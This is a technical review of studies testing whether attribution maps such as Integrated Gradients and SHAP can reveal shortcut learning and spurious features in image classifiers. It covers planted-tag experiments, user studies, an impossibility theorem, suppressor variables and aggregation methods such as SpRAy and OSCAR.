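Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested for both misses and false alarms. They trained networks to sort hand radiographs into five stages of bone development, grade arthritis in knee radiographs from 0 to 4, and recognise ten dog breeds. In each experiment, they added a text tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur to the training images of a single class. For example, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto hand radiographs of children who had not reached puberty.

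To find out whether a network relied on the planted feature, they measured a spurious score. For a feature $c$ that accompanies class $j$, it is

$$SC_{c,j} = P\big(\hat y(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $x$ is an image without the feature. If the network assigns 1,000 radiographs without a tag to other stages, and adding the tag switches 900 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the features, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every feature and every class.

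These cut-offs exclude moderate shortcuts, even dangerous ones. When Nauta and colleagues pasted coloured patches beside skin cancers, their network classified as benign about 78% of the cancers it had previously recognised. Its spurious score on those images would be about 0.78, too low to count as spurious.

The 2022 study compares maps by structural similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. IG, with a black baseline, gave the following results for the tag:

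| Measure | Maps compared | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks on images without a tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal networks on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the ground truth | Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

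IG highlights the tag when a network relies on it, most clearly for dogs, as the known-signal values show. But an auditor can conclude little from this, as the last row shows. On dog photographs, the map's similarity to the ideal map is 0.79 for a network that relies on the tag and 0.77 for one that ignores it, a difference within the margin of error. The gap is clear only for bone age (0.67 against 0.46).

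Multiplication by the input could explain some of these false alarms but not all, because the plain gradient had similar values (0.56, 0.42 and 0.76) without it. Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal values of the four methods and the highest false-alarm values against the ground truth, so it would have ranked first in a test that measured only hits.

Adebayo and colleagues reported similar findings for the stripe. They advise using attribution maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible feature. The auditor should choose images that contain the feature and map the score of the class the feature accompanies. A map of the "late puberty" score might not reveal a tag that the network associates with "pre-puberty".

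### Why the blur stayed hidden

For the background blur, IG's known-signal values fell to 0.19 for bone age, 0.17 for knees and 0.31 for dogs. The networks' spurious scores were above 0.85, so they relied on the blur, but their maps barely resembled the blurred area. On blurred images, the spurious networks' maps were more similar to the normal networks' maps (0.47, 0.33 and 0.47) than to the ideal.

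The black baseline may be one reason, since it hides dark areas and much of the background in a hand radiograph is black. But the plain gradient did about as badly, with values of 0.21, 0.13 and 0.29, so a different baseline might not help much.

The ideal map may also be unrealistic, because it spreads the attribution over the whole blurred area, while a network might recognise the blur from only a few spots. An accurate map would then highlight those spots and score poorly. The size of the failure is also uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix lists a similarity of 0.49 for IG on the blurred bone-age images, in what appears to be the same comparison.

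Even a perfect map would have shown the auditor only where the blur was, without identifying it.

### Can maps warn of a feature that isn't in the image?

An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. The cause-for-concern measure is meant to show whether the maps for those images would still raise suspicion. If the spurious network's maps look the same as a normal network's, the auditor gets no warning. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods don't indicate a shortcut when the feature is unknown.

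This conclusion doesn't follow directly from IG's values for the tag. A similarity of 0.35 is weak by the study's scale, so the two networks' maps differ considerably. But an auditor may not be able to use that difference, because two networks trained on identical, unaltered images also produce different maps if they start from different random weights. If the maps of two normal networks also had a similarity of 0.35, the value would show only the effect of retraining. The study trained five networks for each condition but does not report how similar the normal networks' maps were to each other.

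An auditor also usually has only one network, with no normal counterpart for comparison, and would have to recognise from its maps alone that something was wrong. Even with a second network, low similarity between the two does not show which one has the shortcut.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, make a version of the missing comparison. They trained 100 networks with a planted feature and 100 without it on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier on IG maps from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind a map came from, and tested it on maps of new images from the remaining 60 networks. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. Differences that arise by chance in a single training run can't help the classifier, because none of the test networks were used to train it.

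The planted features were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The table gives the scores for IG on two image datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. "Unrelated" images do not contain the feature and belong to classes that did not appear with it in training.

| Planted feature | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated |
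|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

All the scores are above chance, even for unrelated images, so the maps contain information about the shortcut that retraining alone does not explain. Cardozo and colleagues report that a human viewer sees no obvious sign of a shortcut in the maps of unrelated 3dshapes images, although the classifier was almost always right.

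Similarity scores did not reveal this information. For the square in 3dshapes, the cause-for-concern similarity was 0.828, which Adebayo and colleagues would call high, yet the classifier distinguished the two kinds of network perfectly. Cardozo and colleagues also tested maps of pure noise. These had a known-signal similarity of 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found almost no similarity between random images. The two teams may have scaled their maps differently. A similarity of 0.35 or 0.8 means little unless the same software has also compared maps from retrained normal networks.

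These results don't give auditors a ready-made detector. The classifier learned from the maps of 70 networks known to rely on the feature, and anyone who could train such networks would already know what to look for. The classifier may also have recognised a side effect of the shortcut. A network that can identify a shape from a square in the corner may learn less about the shape itself, so its maps of all shapes may look different. That difference would still be a warning sign, but it wouldn't show the auditor where the feature is. Medical images also vary much more than simple shapes, so the patterns might be harder to find in them.

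### Can people spot the shortcut?

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that the model might rely on spurious features. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

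Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user has chosen, such as floppy ears or a tag. A third set of participants saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
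|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the spurious model without a warning, and only the TCAV group did with one, with a median of 2. TCAV has an advantage here because someone must name the concept before the method can test it, so its users see a score for the tag itself.

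Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps without a warning were less confident in the spurious model than the control group. They gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, and the study marks this result as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so at least half of them would not have advised against using the model. The warning did not lower the median further, which suggests that participants had trouble reading the maps even when they knew what kind of fault to expect.

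None of these participants saw IG or SHAP maps. The study shows that people can fail to use a heat map to make a decision, which is a risk with any attribution method, but it doesn't measure the size of that risk for IG or SHAP. IG multiplies by the difference from a baseline, which SmoothGrad doesn't do, so a bright tag could look quite different on an IG map. A SHAP map that colours the whole tag as one region might be easier to read than an IG or SmoothGrad map.

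The earlier study by Adebayo and colleagues provides some direct evidence about IG. Its 54 participants saw four dog breeds at a time, along with the model's predictions and attribution maps, and gave ratings on the same five-point scale. With plain gradient maps and with SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With IG maps, it was 3 for both models.

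Most participants who saw maps of the spurious model said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but they rejected this model less firmly than the models with other faults. When the fault was mislabelled training images, the median with IG maps was 1, and participants said they had relied mainly on the model's wrong predictions. A shortcut does not cause such errors as long as the correlation holds, so participants lack that clue.

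## What can be proved about inferring reliance from attributions?

Many people who saw attribution maps in these experiments missed the shortcut, and training or clearer displays might have helped them. But two models can have identical maps even though only one of them responds to a feature, so no reader can tell those models apart by their maps.

### Two counterexamples

Suppose that a score depends only on the brightness $x$ of a hospital tag,

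$$f(x) = 4x(1-x)$$

and that the tag has full brightness, $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0, the image and the baseline both score 0, so completeness requires an attribution of 0 from IG and Shapley values alike. The gradient falls steadily from 4 to −4 along the way, and its positive and negative halves cancel. Yet the slope at the image is −4, and dimming the tag by a tenth raises the score from 0 to 0.36. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the tag.

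A large attribution can mislead too. Take the score

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$$

with the image (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. On the straight line from the baseline, the score stops rising halfway, so each pixel has an average gradient of 0.5 and IG gives it 0.5. For Shapley values, whichever pixel comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, which also gives 0.5 each. But deleting either pixel leaves the score at 1, much as deleting the tag barely mattered when the lung alone was nearly enough.

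All four numbers are correct by the definitions of IG and Shapley values. The error is using them to predict what happens when a feature changes.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues generalize such examples in a theorem. They treat the audit as a statistical test between two hypotheses, such as that the model's output stays the same when a feature changes slightly, or that it moves by at least a set amount. The auditor sees one attribution map for one image and applies a rule $h$, which turns the map into a probability of reporting that the model is sensitive to the feature. The rule can be a simple threshold, a coin flip or something much more complex.

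Let $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ be the set of insensitive models, $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ the set of sensitive ones, and $\Phi(f)$ the map of model $f$. The rule's specificity and sensitivity are

$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f))$$

where "inf" means the lowest value over all models in the set. These are worst cases. A rule that catches 999 of 1,000 sensitive models and always misses the last one has a sensitivity of 0, whereas a medical test with that record would have a sensitivity of 99.9%. Bilodeau and colleagues defend the strict version by pointing out that ordinary significance tests also have to keep their error rate for every model that the null hypothesis allows.

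The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete has its usual meaning here, with the average score of the baseline images if there are several. Linear means something narrower than the linearity axiom described earlier. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. Together, the two properties leave no choice about the attributions of such an additive model:

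$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

Here $f_j$ is the function for feature $j$, and $X_j$ is that feature's value in a baseline image. IG and Shapley values with marginal fills satisfy both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem for conditional fills, but it would need a different proof.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if the baseline can differ from the image, at the feature in question, by more than the small change the auditor is interested in. It therefore doesn't cover a black pixel with a black baseline, but the attributions don't help the auditor there either, because IG and Shapley values give that pixel zero whatever the model does.

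The theorem also needs a rich class of possible models. For any behaviour near the image that the auditor wants to detect, the class must include the functions that behave this way near the image and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition because they can reproduce any continuous piecewise linear function. The theorem needs some condition of this kind because an auditor who knew that the model was a weighted sum of pixels could use the map and the baseline to calculate the weight of every pixel that differs between the image and the baseline.

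### The theorem and its proof

For any complete and linear method and any rule,

$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

In the worst case, no rule does better than an auditor who ignores the map and, with probability $\tau$, reports that the model is sensitive. This auditor has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1 - \tau$. For example, a rule that detects each sensitive model with a probability of at least 0.9 also raises a false alarm with a probability of at least 0.9 for some insensitive model.

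The proof constructs two models that share a map. Suppose that a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, that the baseline is 0, and that the auditor cares about changes of up to 0.1. Straight lines connect the scores in this table:

| Brightness of the pixel | Score of the flat model | Score of the steep model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 (image) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
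| Attribution | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Small changes to the pixel don't affect the flat model's score, but they move the steep model's score by half a point. The pixel's attribution is 0.3 in both models, because completeness depends only on the scores at 0.8 and 0. If both scores include the same function of the other pixels, the rest of the two maps is also identical.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that they can always give a sensitive and an insensitive model the same map. They start with any behaviour near the image, extend it in a straight line towards the baseline, and choose the line's slope so that the baseline's score produces the attribution they want. A rule that uses only the map must classify both models as sensitive with the same probability $p$. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$, which proves the theorem.

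A corollary applies this to spurious features, such as a watermark pixel on a radiograph. It compares models whose output doesn't react to small changes in the feature with models whose output changes by at least $\varepsilon$. (The paper's formula compares an output of zero with an output of at least $\varepsilon$, but the accompanying text describes a change in output.) A version for groups of features covers all the pixels of a tag at once, although each pixel still varies only within its own small range.

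Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this failure with the plain gradient, which they claim can always detect sensitivity to small enough changes. Their proof chooses the size of the change separately for each model, so the claim doesn't hold when one size is fixed for a rich class of models. A model can be flat at the image and steep just beyond it, in which case its gradient is zero, like that of a constant model. The gradient has the advantage only if there is a limit on how quickly the model's slope can change.

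### Averages over models

Worst cases might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a family of single-input models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$. They fix $n$ at 2 or more, draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution and explain the output at $x = 1$. The auditor uses the sign of the attribution to predict whether a small increase in $x$ raises the output. They report that this prediction is wrong for more than a quarter of the models if the average of $x^n$ over the baselines is between 0.5 and 1.

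For example, let $n = 2$ and $a = 1$, and let the baseline be 0.9 or −0.9 with equal probability. The output at $x = 1$ is 0 and the average output over the baselines is 0.81, so the attribution is −0.81, even though the slope at $x = 1$ is +1.

The calculation assumes that the baselines average to zero, a condition the published statement leaves out. With the single baseline 0.9 and $n = 2$, the sign is wrong only if $a$ lies between 0.5 and about 0.526, which happens for less than 1% of the models. An auditor's average error rate therefore depends heavily on the baseline, while the worst-case theorem holds for either choice.

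### Experiments on eight datasets

Training might produce networks whose attributions are more informative than the worst case. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how much the output varied. They counted the network as sensitive to the feature if this variation was larger than 80% of comparable variations. A simulated auditor reported sensitivity whenever the absolute attribution was above a threshold, and the researchers tried 40 thresholds.

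On the tabular datasets, on subjects such as wines, credit applications and the age of abalones, SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. Results were similar on a second task, predicting whether a higher or a lower feature value would raise the output more.

The networks correctly classified 99% of handwritten digits (MNIST), 90% of clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) and 80% of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). On these images, every method, including the gradient, performed close to random guessing.

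The image results are weak evidence about hospital tags, because each feature was a single pixel. The researchers sampled ten pixels per test, and changing one by 10% may barely affect any network. With the smallest changes they tried, rounding sometimes left the output unchanged. SHAP masked groups of pixels, so neighbouring pixels could share credit even if the network was sensitive to only one of them. IG with a black baseline assigns zero attribution to black pixels, which make up most of a handwritten digit image. The experiment shows that the maps are poor at picking out individual sensitive pixels, but a tag covers many pixels, and an auditor only needs to find the area.

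### Is removing a tag the same question?

The theorem defines reliance as a reaction to small changes, but an auditor usually wants to know what happens without the tag. For the models in the proof, the attribution correctly measures this. Setting the pixel to its baseline value lowers the scores of the flat and steep models by 0.3 each, which is the attribution in both cases. The same holds for every additive model with a single baseline image, because the formula for $\phi_j$ is the effect of this replacement.

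Attributions can also fail to determine the effect of removing a feature, but only when features interact. For the image (1, 1), the scores $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ have the same map under both IG and Shapley values, with 0.5 for each pixel. Deleting the first pixel leaves the first score unchanged but lowers the second by 0.5. A rule that uses only the map must give the same answer for both models. By the same argument as in the theorem, its sensitivity and specificity for the effect of a deletion add up to at most 1 over any class of models that includes both.

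However, IG and exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy the dummy axiom, so they give zero to a feature that never affects the score. A non-zero attribution therefore proves that the score responds to the feature somewhere on the line from baseline to image (for IG) or in some image that combines features of the two (for Shapley values). In the example of the minimum, both pixels do affect the score, because deleting both lowers it to 0. A non-zero attribution doesn't prove that the score responds to the feature in ordinary images, since the model may respond to it only in the artificial images used in the calculation. The inference also requires an exact calculation, because KernelSHAP with a limited sample can give a non-zero value to a feature that has no effect.

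### Are trained networks like the worst case?

A network could compute the flat and steep models, but they may not be typical of what training produces. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier could often recognise networks with a planted shortcut from their IG maps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the classifier only had to succeed on average over networks that shared a training procedure, and it had learned from examples of networks with and without the shortcut. Maps can therefore help an auditor who knows a lot about how the networks were produced.

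Such knowledge has to be specific. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds if the auditor knows an upper limit on how steep the model can be. The theorem also assumes a single map. A second map with a baseline of 0.7 would tell the flat and steep models apart, with attributions of 0 and 0.5. Running both models on an image with that brightness would also tell them apart, with scores of 0 and −0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying models directly like this.

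### Later results on what explanations can reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues published the final version of their theorem in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites it as support for the more general conjecture that only simple models have useful explanations for every input.

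Günther and colleagues begin with all models that the auditor considers possible and that give the observed output for one input. An explanation narrows this set to the models that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the smaller set is less flexible, meaning that its members are less able to fit random labels (a lower Rademacher complexity). Whether an explanation is informative depends on the starting set. SHAP is uninformative if the model can be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the depth is limited and the sample of random labels is large enough.

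With marginal fills, an input's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep tree can isolate any finite set of other inputs in tiny regions that contain none of these, so the SHAP values barely constrain its outputs there. A shallow tree has too few regions to do this.

Another example from Günther and colleagues resembles a spurious feature. Two features are always equal in the data, like a cloudy lung and a hospital tag that always appear together. A model's SHAP values then depend partly on its outputs for inputs where the two features differ, which never occur in the data. The researchers change those outputs to produce the SHAP values they want, without changing any prediction on real data. In this example SHAP is uninformative even though the possible models are fairly simple.

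In this technical sense, the gradient is "uninformative" over all differentiable functions because it reveals almost nothing about the model away from the explained input. It still gives the exact slope at that input, which may be what the auditor wants to know. An explanation counts as "informative" if it reduces flexibility at all, however slightly. The proofs concern tabular data rather than images, and Günther and colleagues expect that IG might behave differently from the plain gradient because its path covers a larger range of inputs.

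*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable when developers retrain the model, and complete all at once. "Complete" here seems to mean that the ranking has no ties, rather than that the attributions add up to the model's score. In 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining with a different random seed changed which feature had the highest SHAP value.

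The proof uses the fact that equally good models can use correlated features differently. If the lung and the tag always occur together, one network may rely on the lung and another on the tag, so faithful attribution maps of the two networks must differ. The paper also describes methods that average over many models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves correlated features tied. A tie would not help in an audit of one particular network, because the auditor needs to know which feature that network uses.

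### Features that only cancel noise

Even a map that correctly shows what a model uses can suggest a shortcut where there is none. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming, Benedict Clark and co-authors have studied this problem with suppressor variables, which have no statistical relationship with the label but help a model remove noise from another feature.

Suppose that the brightness of the lung in a radiograph is $x_1 = s + n$, where $s$ is the cloudiness caused by disease and $n$ is the effect of the exposure. A corner of the image shows only the exposure, so $x_2 = n$. If exposure has nothing to do with disease, the corner on its own says nothing about the diagnosis. Yet the best model is

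$$f = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

For a patient with $s = 1$ and $n = 2$, the lung value is 3, the corner value is 2, and the output is 1. With a baseline of zeros, IG and Shapley values both attribute 3 to the lung and −2 to the corner. An auditor could easily mistake the strong corner attribution for a sign that the network uses a hospital tag.

Changing the value function changes the attributions but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose $s$ and $n$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. Conditional Shapley values then give 1.25 to the lung and −0.25 to the corner. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for many attribution methods in a similar example with two features. Several methods give the suppressor a non-zero attribution when the features are correlated, and the results for Shapley values vary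 widely with the value function.

Whether this is an error depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls a feature important if it is statistically related to the label. By that definition, any attribution to the corner is a false positive. But the model uses the corner. Replacing its value of 2 with 0 would raise the output from 1 to 3, so a map that assigned the corner zero would misrepresent the calculation. *Feature salience* itself states that the best possible models must use suppressors when they are available. The attribution correctly describes the model and is misleading only if read as a list of features that predict the disease.

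Under the definition used for shortcuts, a spurious feature must predict the label in the collected data, so a pure suppressor isn't one. The map can't show which of the two the corner is, because it contains no information about how the corner relates to the diagnosis. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods which credit suppressors can't be used to answer questions about confounding. An auditor can check the relationship in the data, for example by testing whether the corner's brightness alone predicts the label.

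### Test images with suppressors

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends this work to images in which the informative pixels are known. The benchmark has one linear and three non-linear tasks. In each task, a classifier must distinguish tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. The paper's introduction gives an example of a suppressor in real images, the general lighting conditions, which parts of a photograph's background can reveal.

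One version of the benchmark produces suppressors by smoothing the noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which uses 40,000 of these images at 64 by 64 pixels, explains that smoothing makes background pixels correlate with those of the shape. A background pixel next to the shape then shares some of the shape's noise, so a network can use that pixel to estimate the noise and subtract it.

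In tests of this kind, an attribution scores well if it falls on the shape. *Feature salience* cites results from linear and non-linear tasks as evidence that popular methods often highlight pixels outside the known informative area. However, a network that subtracts noise uses pixels outside the shape, so a faithful map would lose points. The hand-built network of Zhang and colleagues doesn't have this ambiguity. XAI-TRIS still matters to auditors because it measures how often they would be wrong if they assumed that every highlighted pixel predicts the label.

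*Feature salience* describes an experiment that comes closer to an audit. Clark and his co-authors added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another on half of each, and in a third on none. Where it appeared on half of each, it could act as a suppressor, since a network might use it to correct the parts of the animal that it covers. They then tested every network on all three kinds of image, with these AUCs:

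| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The top row shows a shortcut, since performance fell once the watermark stopped predicting the animal, but the attribution maps hardly reflected this. In all three groups of networks, a pixel in the watermarked area received about twice the average attribution if the watermark was visible, and about the average if it wasn't. The presence of the watermark explained 64% of the variation in this ratio for IG and 63% for GradientSHAP. Whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut or as a feature unrelated to the label explained only 2% for either method.

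Suppression doesn't explain the high attributions either, because the watermark's attributions were highest in networks trained without it. Clark and his co-authors conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous the watermark is, almost regardless of the model. This somewhat overstates the case for the networks trained without the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on images where most dogs had a watermark, so the watermark did affect their output, and an accurate map should show some of that effect. The comparison between the other two groups is stronger evidence for the conclusion, because only one of those groups depended on the watermark for its performance.

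Part of the effect comes from how software stores colour. When the researchers coded white as 0 and black as 1, which leaves the picture unchanged to the eye, GradientSHAP gave the watermarked area less attribution than it gave the same area without the watermark. IG showed the same reversal for networks trained on images with the watermark. A baseline of zeros would have this effect on IG because zero then represents white, and the bright watermark is close to white. The study tested one type of network and used each method's default settings.

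A network that uses a watermark only to correct for it doesn't necessarily need repair. The networks trained with the watermark on half of each class did equally well on all three test sets, and *Feature salience* warns that stopping a network from using the watermark this way could lower performance for no benefit. But dependence on a suppressor can still cause errors. If a new hospital crops its radiographs and fills the corners with black, the corner's value drops to 0 and no longer cancels the exposure. The network then outputs 3 for the patient whose output should be 1, even though the corner never predicted the disease in the training data.

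## What can an auditor add to single maps?

Bilodeau and colleagues proved their theorem for an auditor who sees only one attribution map. Most auditors also have hundreds of test images and can run the model as often as they like. They can pool many maps to find patterns that aren't visible in any single map, and they can edit the images and rerun the model.

### Clustering the maps

Pooling maps from many images helps most with rare features. If a tag appears in 1% of the images, an auditor who looks at 20 random maps has an 82% chance of never seeing it. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps of a whole dataset. It computes the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs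 of each layer. SpRAy then shrinks the maps to a low resolution and clusters those with high relevance in the same places. A person inspects each cluster and works out what its images have in common.

SpRAy, a clustering method, revealed that a classifier trained on Pascal VOC used a watermark to recognise horses. The watermark appeared on about 20% of the horse photographs in the training data, according to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025). Clustering is one of the few tools for finding unknown features, because an auditor can run it without already suspecting a watermark.

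But the clusters depend on where the heat lies, not on what it covers. Hinns and Martens point out that a watermark placed in different corners would probably produce several clusters instead of one. A cluster can also reflect something harmless, such as horses that face left. An auditor could cluster IG or SHAP maps in the same way, but a black baseline would hide a dark mark in every map.

### Averaging by named segment

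Hinns and Martens avoid the problem of position by pooling over names. For each image, a segmentation model outlines parts such as "mane", "hooves" and "watermark". If segment $i$ covers the set of pixels $M_i$ and pixel $p$ has attribution $a_p$, the segment's entry in a Segment Attribution Table is

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|} \sum_{p \in M_i} a_p$$

The table ranks the segments by the absolute value of this average. The auditor then averages the ranks or the attributions over many images.

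Using the average instead of the total favours small segments. In the earlier radiograph, the 10-pixel tag would rank far above the lung area, although both contributed equally. As with XRAI, positive and negative attributions within a segment can also cancel out.

An auditor can pool the tables in two ways. Relative aggregation averages a segment's score or rank over only the images that contain it, while absolute aggregation includes every image and counts the segment as zero, or ranks it last, where it is missing. A watermark on 5% of the images can therefore come first under relative aggregation and near the bottom under absolute aggregation.

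To test the tables, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra photographs. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the training zebras had one. It was harder to detect from accuracy, which even at 25% was only 3.6 percentage points higher on a test set with watermarks than on one without. At the highest proportions the gap reached 50 points, because the network classified every image without a watermark as a horse.

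The watermark's rank rose as it became more common in training, so the tables did not reflect only how conspicuous it was. However, the comparison with accuracy is less convincing than it looks. A network that used only the watermark classified every image in the marked test set correctly, so only the zebras in that set must have had watermarks. A zebra that the network already recognises by its stripes is still classified correctly when a watermark is added, so accuracy hardly changes. Pasting the watermark onto horses and counting how many were then classified as zebras would have been a more sensitive test.

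The names also limit what the method can discover. Hinns and Martens gave the segmentation model a list of twelve parts per class, which they had drafted with ChatGPT and edited. For the watermark experiment, they replaced "neck" with "watermark". An auditor who hadn't thought of watermarks would have had no row for them in the table.

### Comparing three models with OSCAR

Some features have no outline to name. A network can recognise a patient's sex from a chest radiograph, but a doctor may be unable to point to the evidence. OSCAR, a method from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), finds out where such evidence lies by training a network to recognise the attribute. It then checks whether the audited network looks in the same places:

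1. The auditor takes three models: the audited model, a reference model trained for the same task on data where the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated, and a model trained on those balanced data to predict the attribute.
2. A program computes a map from each model for every test image, divides the maps into the same regions, and ranks the regions of each map by average attribution, with 1 for the highest.
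3. For each model, it takes the median rank of each region over all the images. This gives one list of ranks per model.
4. It fits a straight line that predicts the audited model's ranks from the reference model's, and another that predicts the attribute model's ranks from the reference model's. The residuals are what the lines fail to predict.
5. The correlation between the two sets of residuals is the partial correlation. It is high if the audited model departs from the reference in the same regions as the attribute model.

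The following invented example has four regions of a face. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the attribute is sex:

| Region | Audited rank | Attribute rank | Reference rank | Audited residual | Attribute residual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Eyes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.06 |
| Mouth | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1.7 | −1.6 | 0.61 |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.24 |

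The contributions add up to the partial correlation of 0.80, apart from rounding. OSCAR displays them, on a different scale, as a map of where the shortcut lies. Most of the correlation comes from the mouth, which the audited model ranks much higher than the reference does. The background also contributes because both residuals are positive there, even though all three models rank it last. A region can therefore be bright on an OSCAR map even if the audited model doesn't use it.

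### What OSCAR found

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces (CelebA), chest radiographs (CheXpert) and brain scans (ADNI). For each dataset, they made sex predict the label almost perfectly in the audited model's training data. The CelebA training data contained 4,975 images of blond women and 4,975 of men who were not blond, but only 25 of blond men and 25 of women who were not blond.

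They also tried to predict sex from the networks' features, using the same kind of test for encoding as earlier work on age. The table compares the partial correlations, over different ways of dividing the image, with the AUCs for predicting sex:

| Data and network | Partial correlation | AUC for sex, audited model | AUC for sex, reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
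| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| ADNI, 3D ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

Except for InceptionV3 on CheXpert, sex was almost as easy to decode from the reference models as from the audited ones, yet the reference models had much better worst-group accuracy. An auditor who tested only whether the models encoded sex would have been almost equally concerned about both.

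The partial correlation fell as the researchers weakened the shortcut by adding images of the two rare combinations to the training data, reaching around zero for CheXpert and below zero for CelebA. But a higher partial correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the shortcut does a network more harm. On CelebA, ResNet-50 had the higher partial correlation, while InceptionV3 had the lower worst-group accuracy (17% against 21%).

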